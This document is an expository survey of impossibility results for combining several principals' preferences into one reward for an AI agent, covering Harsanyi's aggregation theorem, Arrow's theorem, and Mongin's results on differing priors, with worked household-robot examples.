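# Impossibility results for aggregating several principals' objectives into one reward

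## Rewards, principals and what an impossibility result says

An AI system that acts for several people needs a rule for combining what they want. The common rule is to put a number on each person's wishes, multiply it by a fixed weight, add the results and have the system pursue the total. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when such a total can represent everyone's wishes and when no total can. Many are impossibility results, which are proofs that several requirements contradict one another even though each is reasonable alone.

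Suppose Alice and Bob own a household robot that needs a single number to maximise when it divides a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to Alice, cut it in half or give the whole cake to Bob. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assign each person a value of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Adding Alice's value to Bob's gives 30, 40 and 30 for the three options, so the robot cuts the cake in half. The sum works here because Alice and Bob measure benefit on the same scale, they agree about the facts, the cake is available now, and neither of them minds how the total is divided.

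### The agent and its reward

Alice and Bob are the principals, which means the agent acts on their behalf. Critch and Russell allow principals to be individuals, companies or nation states. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, such as a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. It is an agent because it follows a policy, a rule that gives its action for each state or history. A state describes the situation at one moment (who is at home, what is in the fridge). A history is the whole record of what the agent has observed and done so far.

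In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by numerical feedback, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, is the number by which value shrinks for each period of delay, so the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

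A low discount factor γ represents impatience because it gives later rewards less weight. A robot that earns 10 on each of three days collects 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 if γ is 0.9, but only 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 if γ is 0.5.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, as when an agent gets five points for washing the dishes. If the agent gets the points only when Bob washed the dishes last time, the reward is not Markovian unless the state records who washed them last.

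### Expected utility and its four axioms

The standard argument that numbers can represent people's preferences is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between uncertain prospects, such as a coin toss for the whole cake. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the expected utility of a prospect is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. With the numbers above, the coin toss is worth 15 to Alice, so she would rather have half the cake for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that expected utility can represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences obey four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, using fruit and chocolate as examples.

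Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them; having no view violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. It does not, so her preferences are incomplete.

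Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The same encyclopedia entry gives the usual argument for it. Alex has 100 dollars and one of three computers. He prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and he will pay a dollar for each swap to one he prefers. After three swaps he has his original computer and 97 dollars.

The independence axiom made early readers sceptical of the theorem. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered a choice between two coin flips with the same odds. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the first flip, since the outcome on tails is the same. The continuity axiom requires that if someone ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly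 as good to them as the banana. Continuity therefore rules out goods so important that no chance of losing them, however small, is worth taking.

The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's utility scale. Bob's values of 0, 20 and 30 describe the same preferences as 0, 200 and 300, and his choices between prospects cannot show which set is right. But if the robot adds Alice's original numbers to Bob's larger ones, the three options score 30, 220 and 300, and Bob gets the whole cake. Giving Bob's utility a weight of one tenth restores the original totals, but someone has to choose that weight because the four axioms do not determine it.

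### Unanimity before and after the event

Most theorems about combining preferences begin with a Pareto condition, which requires the combined ranking to agree with the principals whenever they are unanimous. Three versions of this condition are relevant here.

Under Pareto indifference, two options must tie in the combined ranking if every principal is indifferent between them. If neither Alice nor Bob cares which room the robot vacuums first, the robot's objective must not favour either room.

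Weak Pareto requires that if every principal strictly prefers one option to another, the combined ranking places the preferred option higher. Alice and Bob would both rather have the robot cook than stand idle, so cooking must rank higher.

Strong Pareto requires the combined ranking to favour an option if at least one principal prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. If Alice likes music while the robot works and Bob does not mind, music must rank higher. Weak Pareto does not decide this case, because it applies only when every principal prefers the option.

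Pareto indifference and weak Pareto are independent, since a rule can satisfy either one and violate the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) chooses Pareto indifference because of cases where everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options. Pareto indifference allows the combined ranking to go against the sociopath in such cases, whereas strong Pareto would require it to follow the sociopath's preference.

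An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another. All three ways of dividing the cake are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another leaves somebody with less cake. Pareto optimality therefore rules out some options but usually leaves more than one.

These conditions change meaning when the outcome is uncertain. Mahtani (2017) points out in *The ex ante pareto principle* that writers sometimes compare outcomes and sometimes compare actions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Principals judge ex post when they evaluate the outcome itself, and ex ante when they judge before the outcome, each using their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates the difference with two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose each would fight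 only if his chance were above one half, and each puts it at 80%.

Ex ante: both men prefer the duel, so a Pareto condition applied at this point recommends it.

Ex post: one man has won and the other has lost, and there is no unanimity left to respect.

No single set of probabilities could justify both men's eagerness, since their chances of winning cannot add up to 160%. Philosophers call such agreement spurious unanimity, and it is the main reason to doubt that ex ante agreement always deserves respect. Critch and Russell nevertheless define a Pareto-optimal policy ex ante. Each principal computes a policy's expected utility from his or her own prior, the probabilities held before the agent starts to observe. One argument for this choice is that the principals must agree on a policy before they hand over control, when they have only their own beliefs to rely on.

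### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward, a single number received at each step. This is the reward hypothesis. If it holds, one such reward is enough to describe any task, including serving Alice and Bob.

Bowling and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis takes for granted. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories and add a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Take any two futures and put the same extra step in front of both. By the fifth axiom the extra step may weaken the preference between them, by a factor γ that can vary from one kind of step to another, but may not reverse it. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms, and only those, have a utility of the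 form

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. In words, the value of a future is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of what follows. The reward r is Markovian, and the authors extend the result to the case where the goal belongs to a designer and not to the agent.

Having many goals does not refute the hypothesis. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, whom *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes, observed that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is critical of the hypothesis but acknowledges that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that a richer state can account for weights that change with context. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a taxi that must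 balance safety, punctuality and energy use. This is not a counterexample as long as the taxi's designer can settle the trade-offs.

With several principals, the combined ranking must satisfy the axioms too, and a sensible-looking rule for combining Alice's and Bob's wishes may break one even if each of them satisfies them all. Suppose the robot plans the evening to maximise Alice's expected utility, provided that Bob's expected utility does not fall below 0. A quiet evening is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, a loud party is worth 4 and −2, and a night of Bob's favourite films is worth 0 and 2. The robot ranks the quiet evening above the party because the party leaves Bob below 0. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these and the film night. The gamble between the quiet evening and the film night averages 0.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob, while the gamble between the party and the film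 night averages 2 and 0. Bob's expected utility stays at or above 0 in both gambles, so the robot now prefers the one with the party, which is better for Alice. This reversal violates independence, so no scalar reward, maximised in expectation, ranks the plans this way. Bowling and colleagues construct a case with the same structure to show that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

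When no rule satisfies every axiom, one can fault either the rule or an axiom. Bowling and colleagues observe that vector-valued rewards, which keep the objectives separate, can express more than scalar ones, but only by violating at least one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a different lesson from the same restrictions. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's purpose, because a scalar reward cannot encode goals that resist comparison or have no common measure. The disagreement is about whether rationality requires a group to satisfy the axioms, as it perhaps requires one person to, and mathematics cannot settle that question.

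### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem lists some conditions and proves that no rule meets all of them. Designers can still combine preferences, but any rule they use will break at least one condition. The theorem is useful in practice because designers therefore have to find out which condition their rule breaks and decide whether the loss is tolerable.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility result in 1951. In an old puzzle about voting, one voter ranks three options ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He proved that with more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five conditions below, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*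 (2014) sets out in their modern form.

| Condition | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure copes with every combination of individual rankings | Majority voting, where opinions line up along one dimension |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, never a cycle | Procedures that give each member of some group a veto |
| Weak Pareto | Unanimous strict preferences prevail | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever people want |
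| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Points systems such as the Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail | Rule by one person's ranking |

Arrow called the conditions "value judgments", and some are much easier to give up than others. If Alice, Bob and their daughter vote on the thermostat, each probably has a favourite temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people with such preferences never cycles, and that the middle person's favourite wins. The family can therefore give up the unrestricted domain condition when voting on the thermostat.

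Points systems have a more awkward drawback. In a Borda count over four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, and so on down to 1 for their last. If one voter ranks the options ABCD and two rank them BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom of their list, B's score falls to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

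Arrow's procedures receive only rankings. Both principals in the cake example rank a whole cake above half and half above none, and they would give the same rankings if half a cake were worth only 10 to each of them. The totals would then be 30, 20 and 30, and cutting the cake would be the worst choice instead of the best. Arrow deliberately left out how much each person values an option, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even when procedures receive utilities, if each person's scale can be stretched separately, as Bob's was when 20 and 30 became 200 and 300. If gains and losses can be compared between people, some procedures do meet the counterparts of Arrow's conditions, including adding up utilities.

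Theorems about weighted sums use richer information than Arrow's theorem does, because they give each principal a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that the combined objective must be a weighted sum of these functions, under conditions that include shared probabilities. Impossibility results appear when the principals' beliefs or discount factors differ, or when someone asks for a kind of fairness that the axioms exclude. Asking the principals more about what they want can offer a way around Arrow's theorem, but it helps little here because these results hold even for an agent that knows every principal's utility function exactly. The agent's designer has to give up something, such as respect for ex ante unanimity, a reward that ignores the past, or the independence axiom.

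## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum of utilities

The main argument for adding up principals' utilities comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each member's preferences and the group's combined ranking all obey the expected-utility axioms. The only link he required between the members and the group was Pareto indifference, which means that if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too. From these assumptions he derived that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

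Pitis gives the theorem in a form that suits artificial agents. The principals, numbered 1 to n, and the aggregate (the combined ranking that the agent follows) all rank the same lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and together they satisfy Pareto indifference. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be expected-utility functions for the principals and U one for the aggregate. Then there are fixed numbers c, w₁, …, wₙ such that, for every lottery p,

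U(p) = c + w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p)

The constant c does not affect choices, but the weights do. The weights are the same for every lottery, so the agent cannot count Alice for more on some questions and Bob for more on others. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* shows what can happen if the weights vary. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. Suppose the agent doubles Bob's weight on prostate cancer and Alice's on breast cancer, because those diseases mostly affect men and women respectively. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the agent chooses the cure that neither of them prefers.

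### Why the aggregate has to be a sum

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes expected utility by the same amount whatever the starting lottery. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, uses this fact in a short proof for any finite number of outcomes, which can be illustrated with three. We can reuse the cake example, but with half a cake now worth 15 to each principal.

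| Outcome | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Half each | 15 | 15 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Suppose a lottery gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. Moving 1/6 from the even split to the other two outcomes, in equal shares, changes the probabilities to 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 15 before and after the change, so Pareto indifference requires the robot to be indifferent too. Because the robot's expected utility is also linear in the probabilities, its value for the even split must be halfway between its values for the two whole-cake outcomes. A robot that assigned 1 to the even split and 0 to the other outcomes would violate Pareto indifference, because its expected utility would fall from 1/3 to 1/6 although both principals are indifferent. Values of 10, 5 and 0, which are one third of Alice's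 utilities, satisfy the condition.

The general proof treats each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. Suppose the robot's vector is not a weighted sum of the principals' vectors plus a constant. Then it has a nonzero component perpendicular to all the principals' vectors and to (1, 1, …, 1). Shifting a lottery's probabilities slightly in that component's direction keeps their total at 1 and leaves every principal's expected utility unchanged, but raises the robot's. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so the robot's utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals' plus a constant. In the cake example, the probabilities moved in the direction (1, −2, 1).

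*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a more intuitive argument. Suppose the robot can do a chore for Alice, for Bob, for both or for neither, and each of them cares only about their own chore. One plan uses a coin flip to choose between doing both chores and doing neither, while another uses it to choose between Alice's chore and Bob's. Each principal has an even chance of getting their chore done under either plan, so the aggregate must rank the plans equally. If doing neither chore is worth 0, the value of doing both must then equal the value of doing only Alice's plus the value of doing only Bob's.

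This argument only works if the principals' outcomes can occur in any combination, which is not true of the cake, since Alice and Bob cannot both have all of it. Harsanyi's proof depended on the same assumption without stating it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Michael Resnik with noticing the gap in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. By then, several mathematicians had proved the theorem without it, but in their version the weights may not be unique. For example, the robot's values of 10, 5 and 0 equal one third of Alice's utility with no weight on Bob's, but they also equal 10 minus one third of Bob's utility, or four thirds of Alice's utility plus Bob's utility, minus 30.

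### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A robot that dislikes cutting cakes might assign 1 to either whole-cake outcome and 0 to the even split. With the original numbers, where half a cake is worth 20 to each principal, the robot's utility equals 4 minus one tenth of the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. It satisfies Pareto indifference trivially, because no two different lotteries leave both principals indifferent. But the robot prefers a coin toss for the whole cake to the even split, even though both principals prefer the even split.

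Stronger conditions rule this out. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses the results that the economist John Weymark collected in 1991.

| Condition on the aggregate | What the weights can be |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Positive, zero or negative |
| Semistrong Pareto: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the aggregate | Zero or positive |
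| Strong Pareto: in addition, the aggregate strictly prefers p if anyone does | Positive |

Once the utility functions are fixed, the weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each principal, there are two lotteries between which only that principal has a preference. Without this condition, even strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, construct a case in which negative weights also fit. Suppose the utility of Alice and Bob's daughter always equals the sum of her parents' utilities. Giving all three a weight of 1 then produces the same totals as giving each parent 3 and the daughter −1. A negative weight is therefore not always evidence that the agent works against that principal.

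### Rewards over time

The weighted sum carries over to decisions made in sequence if the principals share one discount factor γ. Write Vᵢ for principal i's expected discounted total from the present onwards, and Rᵢ(s, a) for the reward that principal assigns to action a in state s. If the rewards are Markovian,

Vᵢ(now) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γVᵢ(next)

where Vᵢ(next) is an average over the states that might follow. Multiplying each principal's equation by a weight and adding them up gives

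ΣwᵢVᵢ(now) = ΣwᵢRᵢ(s, a) + γΣwᵢVᵢ(next)

The combined value has the same form as each principal's, with ΣwᵢRᵢ(s, a) as its reward. Each term depends only on the current state and action, so the combined reward is also Markovian.

Suppose γ is 0.9, Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is 2. Today the robot cooks, which is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Tomorrow it cleans the garage, which is worth 0 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Alice's total is 4 and Bob's is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the weighted sum is 4 + 2 × 5.5 = 15. If the robot instead combines the two rewards each day before discounting, it gets 6 today and 10 tomorrow, and 6 + 0.9 × 10 is also 15.

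The derivation requires the principals to agree on the probabilities of the next state, since otherwise they would average over the possible next states differently. It also requires them to share the same discount factor γ, although Pitis lets γ vary between states and actions. If Alice's γ were 0.5 and Bob's 0.9, no single γ could be taken outside the sum. Pitis criticizes researchers who merge the objectives of several tasks for assuming equal discounting without justifying it.

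### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the choice of weights to the designer, and their effect depends on the arbitrary unit of each utility function, as in the example where Bob's scale for cake grew tenfold. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between a film, a walk and a concert. Alice's utilities are 10, 6 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 5 and 8. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 11 and 8, so they go for a walk. Tripling Bob's numbers makes the totals 10, 21 and 24, so they go to the concert. Halving his original numbers makes them 10, 8.5 and 4, so they watch the film.

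An obvious remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, but the result then depends on which outcomes are on the list. With the original list, the walk has the highest total, 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225, against 1 for each of the others. If the list also includes a helicopter flight worth 80 to Bob and nothing to Alice, Bob's score for the walk drops to about 0.06. The film then beats the walk by 1 to 0.66, even if the flight sells out before they choose. This rescaling is one of many ways to compare people, and the expected-utility axioms give no reason to prefer it.

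Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial decision-maker must act as if he made them, just as a rational gambler must act as if he assigned probabilities. John Broome, who did much to popularise the theorem, holds that it presupposes such comparisons. As Nebel explains in a forum comment, Broome also thinks its conclusion shows how to make them, because to judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's is to compare the benefits. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi and with Nebel's later work, on which the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons. In their account, the weights convert each person's scale into units of moral value.

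They also show what would justify equal weights. Suppose that levels of well-being are comparable between people, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Then the same utility function works for everyone, apart from constants that don't affect choices, and the aggregate is an unweighted sum. This helps a designer who can already tell when Alice and Bob are equally well off, which can't be determined from their preferences between lotteries.

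The theorem also assumes that the principals share the same probabilities, since they all rank the same lotteries and accept the chances those lotteries specify. Pitis suggests that the agent could use its own probabilities to calculate each principal's expected utility, which may produce preferences the principal would not express. Mongin explains in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that without such a step, strong Pareto and an expected-utility aggregate are in general incompatible when the principals differ in both their probabilities and their utilities.

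### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen replied that the result was "primarily a representation theorem". A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes how someone ranks gambles, but the axioms do not connect its numbers to that person's well-being.

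Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who think Sen is right about this, illustrate the gap with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Suppose two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both totals are 10. The utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so an agent that maximises their sum prefers equality. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because gains to people who are worse off count for more. The theorem supports utilitarianism if it is best for each person to maximise expected well-being, because utility is then proportional to well-being up to a constant. It supports prioritarianism if being risk-averse about well-being is better for them.

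Weymark added that even the linear form of the aggregate is a matter of convention. Squaring all of Alice's and Bob's utilities in the cake example would not change how either of them ranks the outcomes. The robot's objective would then be a sum of the square roots of the new utilities, and it would lead to the same choices.

Harsanyi did not accept Sen's objection. If social policy maximises a sum of people's utilities, he wrote, declining to call those utilities welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he failed to grasp Sen's point but had some excuse. Workers storing cubic packages of various sizes can easily tell which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to side length, face area or volume, and their usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "well-being"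 was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s, when people could say which life was better but had no settled unit for how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to adopt expected utility as the unit, and relative to that unit his conclusion is utilitarian, except that the weights may be unequal.

There are other candidates for the unit. Health economists ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over a lifetime. Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, counted just-noticeable differences in pleasure. The number of candidates makes Greaves's claim of indeterminacy more plausible, but it also means that someone who prefers one of the other units has been given no reason to switch.

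Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with a proof. They begin with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured independently of any gambles, as Sen had asked. They then assume that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but it still orders riskless outcomes by total well-being. If enough combinations of well-being are possible, the two sums can agree only if each person's utility is a linear function of that person's well-being. Any other aggregate that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then be a weighted sum of well-being.

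The argument here depends mostly on the assumption that an extension exists. None exists with the square-root utilities, because the observer is indifferent between 5 units each and 10 for either person alone, and no positively weighted sum of the utilities ranks those three allocations equally. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions for everybody else should accept them for utilitarianism too. That seems fair, but a critic who believes that people are reasonably cautious about their own well-being can answer that utilitarianism fails the conditions.

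The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* goes further and calls the linear form an artefact. It scores holidays for remoteness and duration, each from 0 to 1, and defines the remoteness of a lottery between two holidays as their average remoteness. If a holiday's value depends only on the two scores and obeys the expectation rule, and if the most remote trip and the longest stay count equally, the value must be remoteness plus duration. The same derivation works whether one measures remoteness in kilometres or in their logarithm, which is absurd. The post is right that averaging the scores is a strong assumption about holidays. But the analogy is weaker for principals who have preferences between lotteries, because those preferences determine which scale can correctly be averaged. Replacing Alice's utilities with their logarithms would misdescribe the gambles she would take.

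### The argument for a system that serves humanity

A designer can use the theorem without believing that utility measures well-being. One example is the forum post on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that an AI serving humanity must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, because under any other rule it might make a choice that is worse for every person.

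The post assumes that people and the AI obey the expected-utility axioms, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everybody does, and that there is at least one pair of options, C and D, for which everybody prefers C to D. These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If we mix A with a small chance of C, and B with the same chance of D, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance is. By continuity, the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that it cannot strictly prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them.

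Many people would want the AI to value equality in addition to people's utilities. According to the post, the case for equality comes from aversion to risk, which individual utilities already include, and an extra term for equality would sometimes make the AI go against everyone's preferences. For example, suppose cutting the cake wastes some crumbs, so that half is worth 14 to each principal, and the robot adds a bonus of 5 for an equal division. The even split scores 28 + 5 = 33, and a coin toss for the whole cake scores 30. The robot therefore cuts the cake, although Alice and Bob would each have preferred the coin toss, which is worth an expected 15 to each of them.

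Some commenters felt that the post treated the theorem as binding, when anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject a premise. One asked why disagreeing with everybody in some possible case should outweigh the drawbacks of a weighted sum. The author replied that nobody would object to adding a special rule that makes the AI choose whatever is best for everyone, and that an AI which needs such a rule is worse than one that breaks the axioms. Others worried about "utility monsters", beings who get far more utility from resources than anyone else. The author answered that the AI can give them a small weight, which is consistent with the theorem but means that preventing the feared outcome depends on how the weights are chosen. The author conceded that the argument needs a fixed population with fixed preferences, because if the sum followed the people alive at each moment, anyone could shift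 it by creating, destroying or altering people.

The hardest objection concerns bargaining. Suppose one person wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples, and each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off has to prefer a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance, to certain paperclips or certain staples. No expected-utility maximiser can have this preference, because the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results and cannot exceed both. The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar conflict in 1967 to argue that fairness can justify breaking the independence axiom. One commenter in the thread replied that the two could toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximises a weighted sum, with weights set by the result.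 The objector accepted that this would work, but pointed out that the compromise would then come from the coin toss and the AI would not share the preference it was built to serve. Another commenter doubted that everyone deserves a guarantee of being no worse off, since a kidnapper loses when the AI frees the captive. The objector answered that, in practice, people who expect to lose have a reason to shut the project down before it starts.

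## Principals who disagree about probabilities in a single decision

Harsanyi's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as coin tosses. Most decisions depend on events whose probabilities people disagree about, such as tomorrow's weather. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of such decisions replaces lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Anyone whose preferences between acts obey Savage's axioms maximises expected utility under some prior, which may differ from other people's. An agent that serves several principals needs its own prior as well as a utility function to obey the same axioms.

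### Two theorems about dictators

The natural procedure is to combine the principals' priors into one, combine their utilities separately, and then maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, made four assumptions about such a procedure:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
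- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- Where the members' beliefs agree, the group adopts them.
- The group's choices are Pareto-optimal, judged ex ante.

They proved that the only procedures that satisfy all four let one member dictate the group's beliefs.

A robot that uses a single prior to maximise a weighted sum of its principals' utilities can reject a bet that both of them prefer. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%. The robot can cut a cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them, or it can give Alice the whole cake if it rains and Bob the whole cake if it stays dry. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, so each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 from the bet and prefers it. A robot with equal weights and a prior of 50% values the bet at 30 and the even split at 40, so it cuts the cake. Adopting Alice's prior would not change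 this, because the bet produces a total of 30 in any weather. To accept the bet, the robot would also have to favour one of them, for example by ignoring Bob's utility and putting the chance of rain above two thirds.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the assumption that beliefs and values are combined separately. He required only that the principals and the group all obey Savage's axioms and that the group satisfy a Pareto condition. In a later paper Mongin obtained the same results in a simpler framework, where the argument for two people takes a few lines. As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, but now each principal uses their own prior. Call the weights a and b. Leaving out constants, an outcome x in state s then contributes

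a · p_A(s) · u_A(x) + b · p_B(s) · u_B(x)

to the group's total, where p_A and p_B are Alice's and Bob's priors. With equal weights, Alice's utility counts four times as much as Bob's if it rains, and Bob's counts four times as much as Alice's if it stays dry. But Savage's axioms require the group to use the same utility function in every state. If Alice and Bob differ in both their priors and their utilities, this is possible only if a or b is zero. The other person then dictates the group's prior and its utility function. Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, so no group preference satisfies it, and even a dictatorship fails.

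With more than two principals, the result depends on how diverse they are.

| Diversity among the principals | Pareto indifference or weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| No prior is a linear combination of the others | One principal dictates the utilities | Impossible, unless all utility functions are equivalent or exact opposites |
| No utility function is a linear combination of the others plus a constant | One principal dictates the prior | Impossible, unless all priors are the same |

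If both kinds of diversity are present, weak Pareto implies that one person dictates both the group's probabilities and its utilities. Pareto indifference also allows an inverse dictator, whose utilities the group adopts with the sign reversed. The condition on utilities amounts to the one that made the weights unique in Harsanyi's theorem.

Without such diversity, a fair compromise may exist. Suppose Alice has a friend who shares her tastes but holds Bob's prior, and Bob has a friend who shares his tastes but holds Alice's. The sum of all four expected utilities equals, up to a constant factor, the expected value of u_A + u_B under the average of the two priors. If the group ranks options by this sum, it satisfies Savage's axioms and strong Pareto without a dictator. However, few groups have tastes and priors balanced in this way.

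Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for many combinations of beliefs and values, and its dictator determines only the group's beliefs. Mongin's theorem applies to one group with fixed preferences, and its dictator may determine the group's prior, its utilities or both. Mongin's theorem also holds when the group's prior depends on what the principals want, so a designer cannot avoid it that way.

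Another way to avoid the impossibility is to let the utility of an outcome depend on the state. The formula above is then a legitimate objective, and it satisfies every Pareto condition. Mongin considers this a poor solution because the group's preferences no longer determine its prior. For example, doubling the odds of rain against dry weather and halving all the utilities in rainy states would lead to the same choices. When he added assumptions that fix the prior, he again got dictatorship in the states where the principals' utilities are diverse enough. Still, the formula is a natural starting point for an agent that makes many decisions, and in that setting it leads to weights that change with observations.

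### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel to argue that the Pareto condition is at fault. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each man's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, so both prefer to fight.

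If the two men agreed on the probability that each would win, at most one of them would want to duel. Let p be the probability that the first man wins. His expected utility is 6p − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6p, which add up to −4 whatever p is. A group with a single prior can favour the duel only if it gives one man more than five times the weight of the other and puts his chance of winning above five sixths.

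In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on a preference but not on the reasons for it. His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country would welcome the end of the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. Others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but their predictions cannot both be right.

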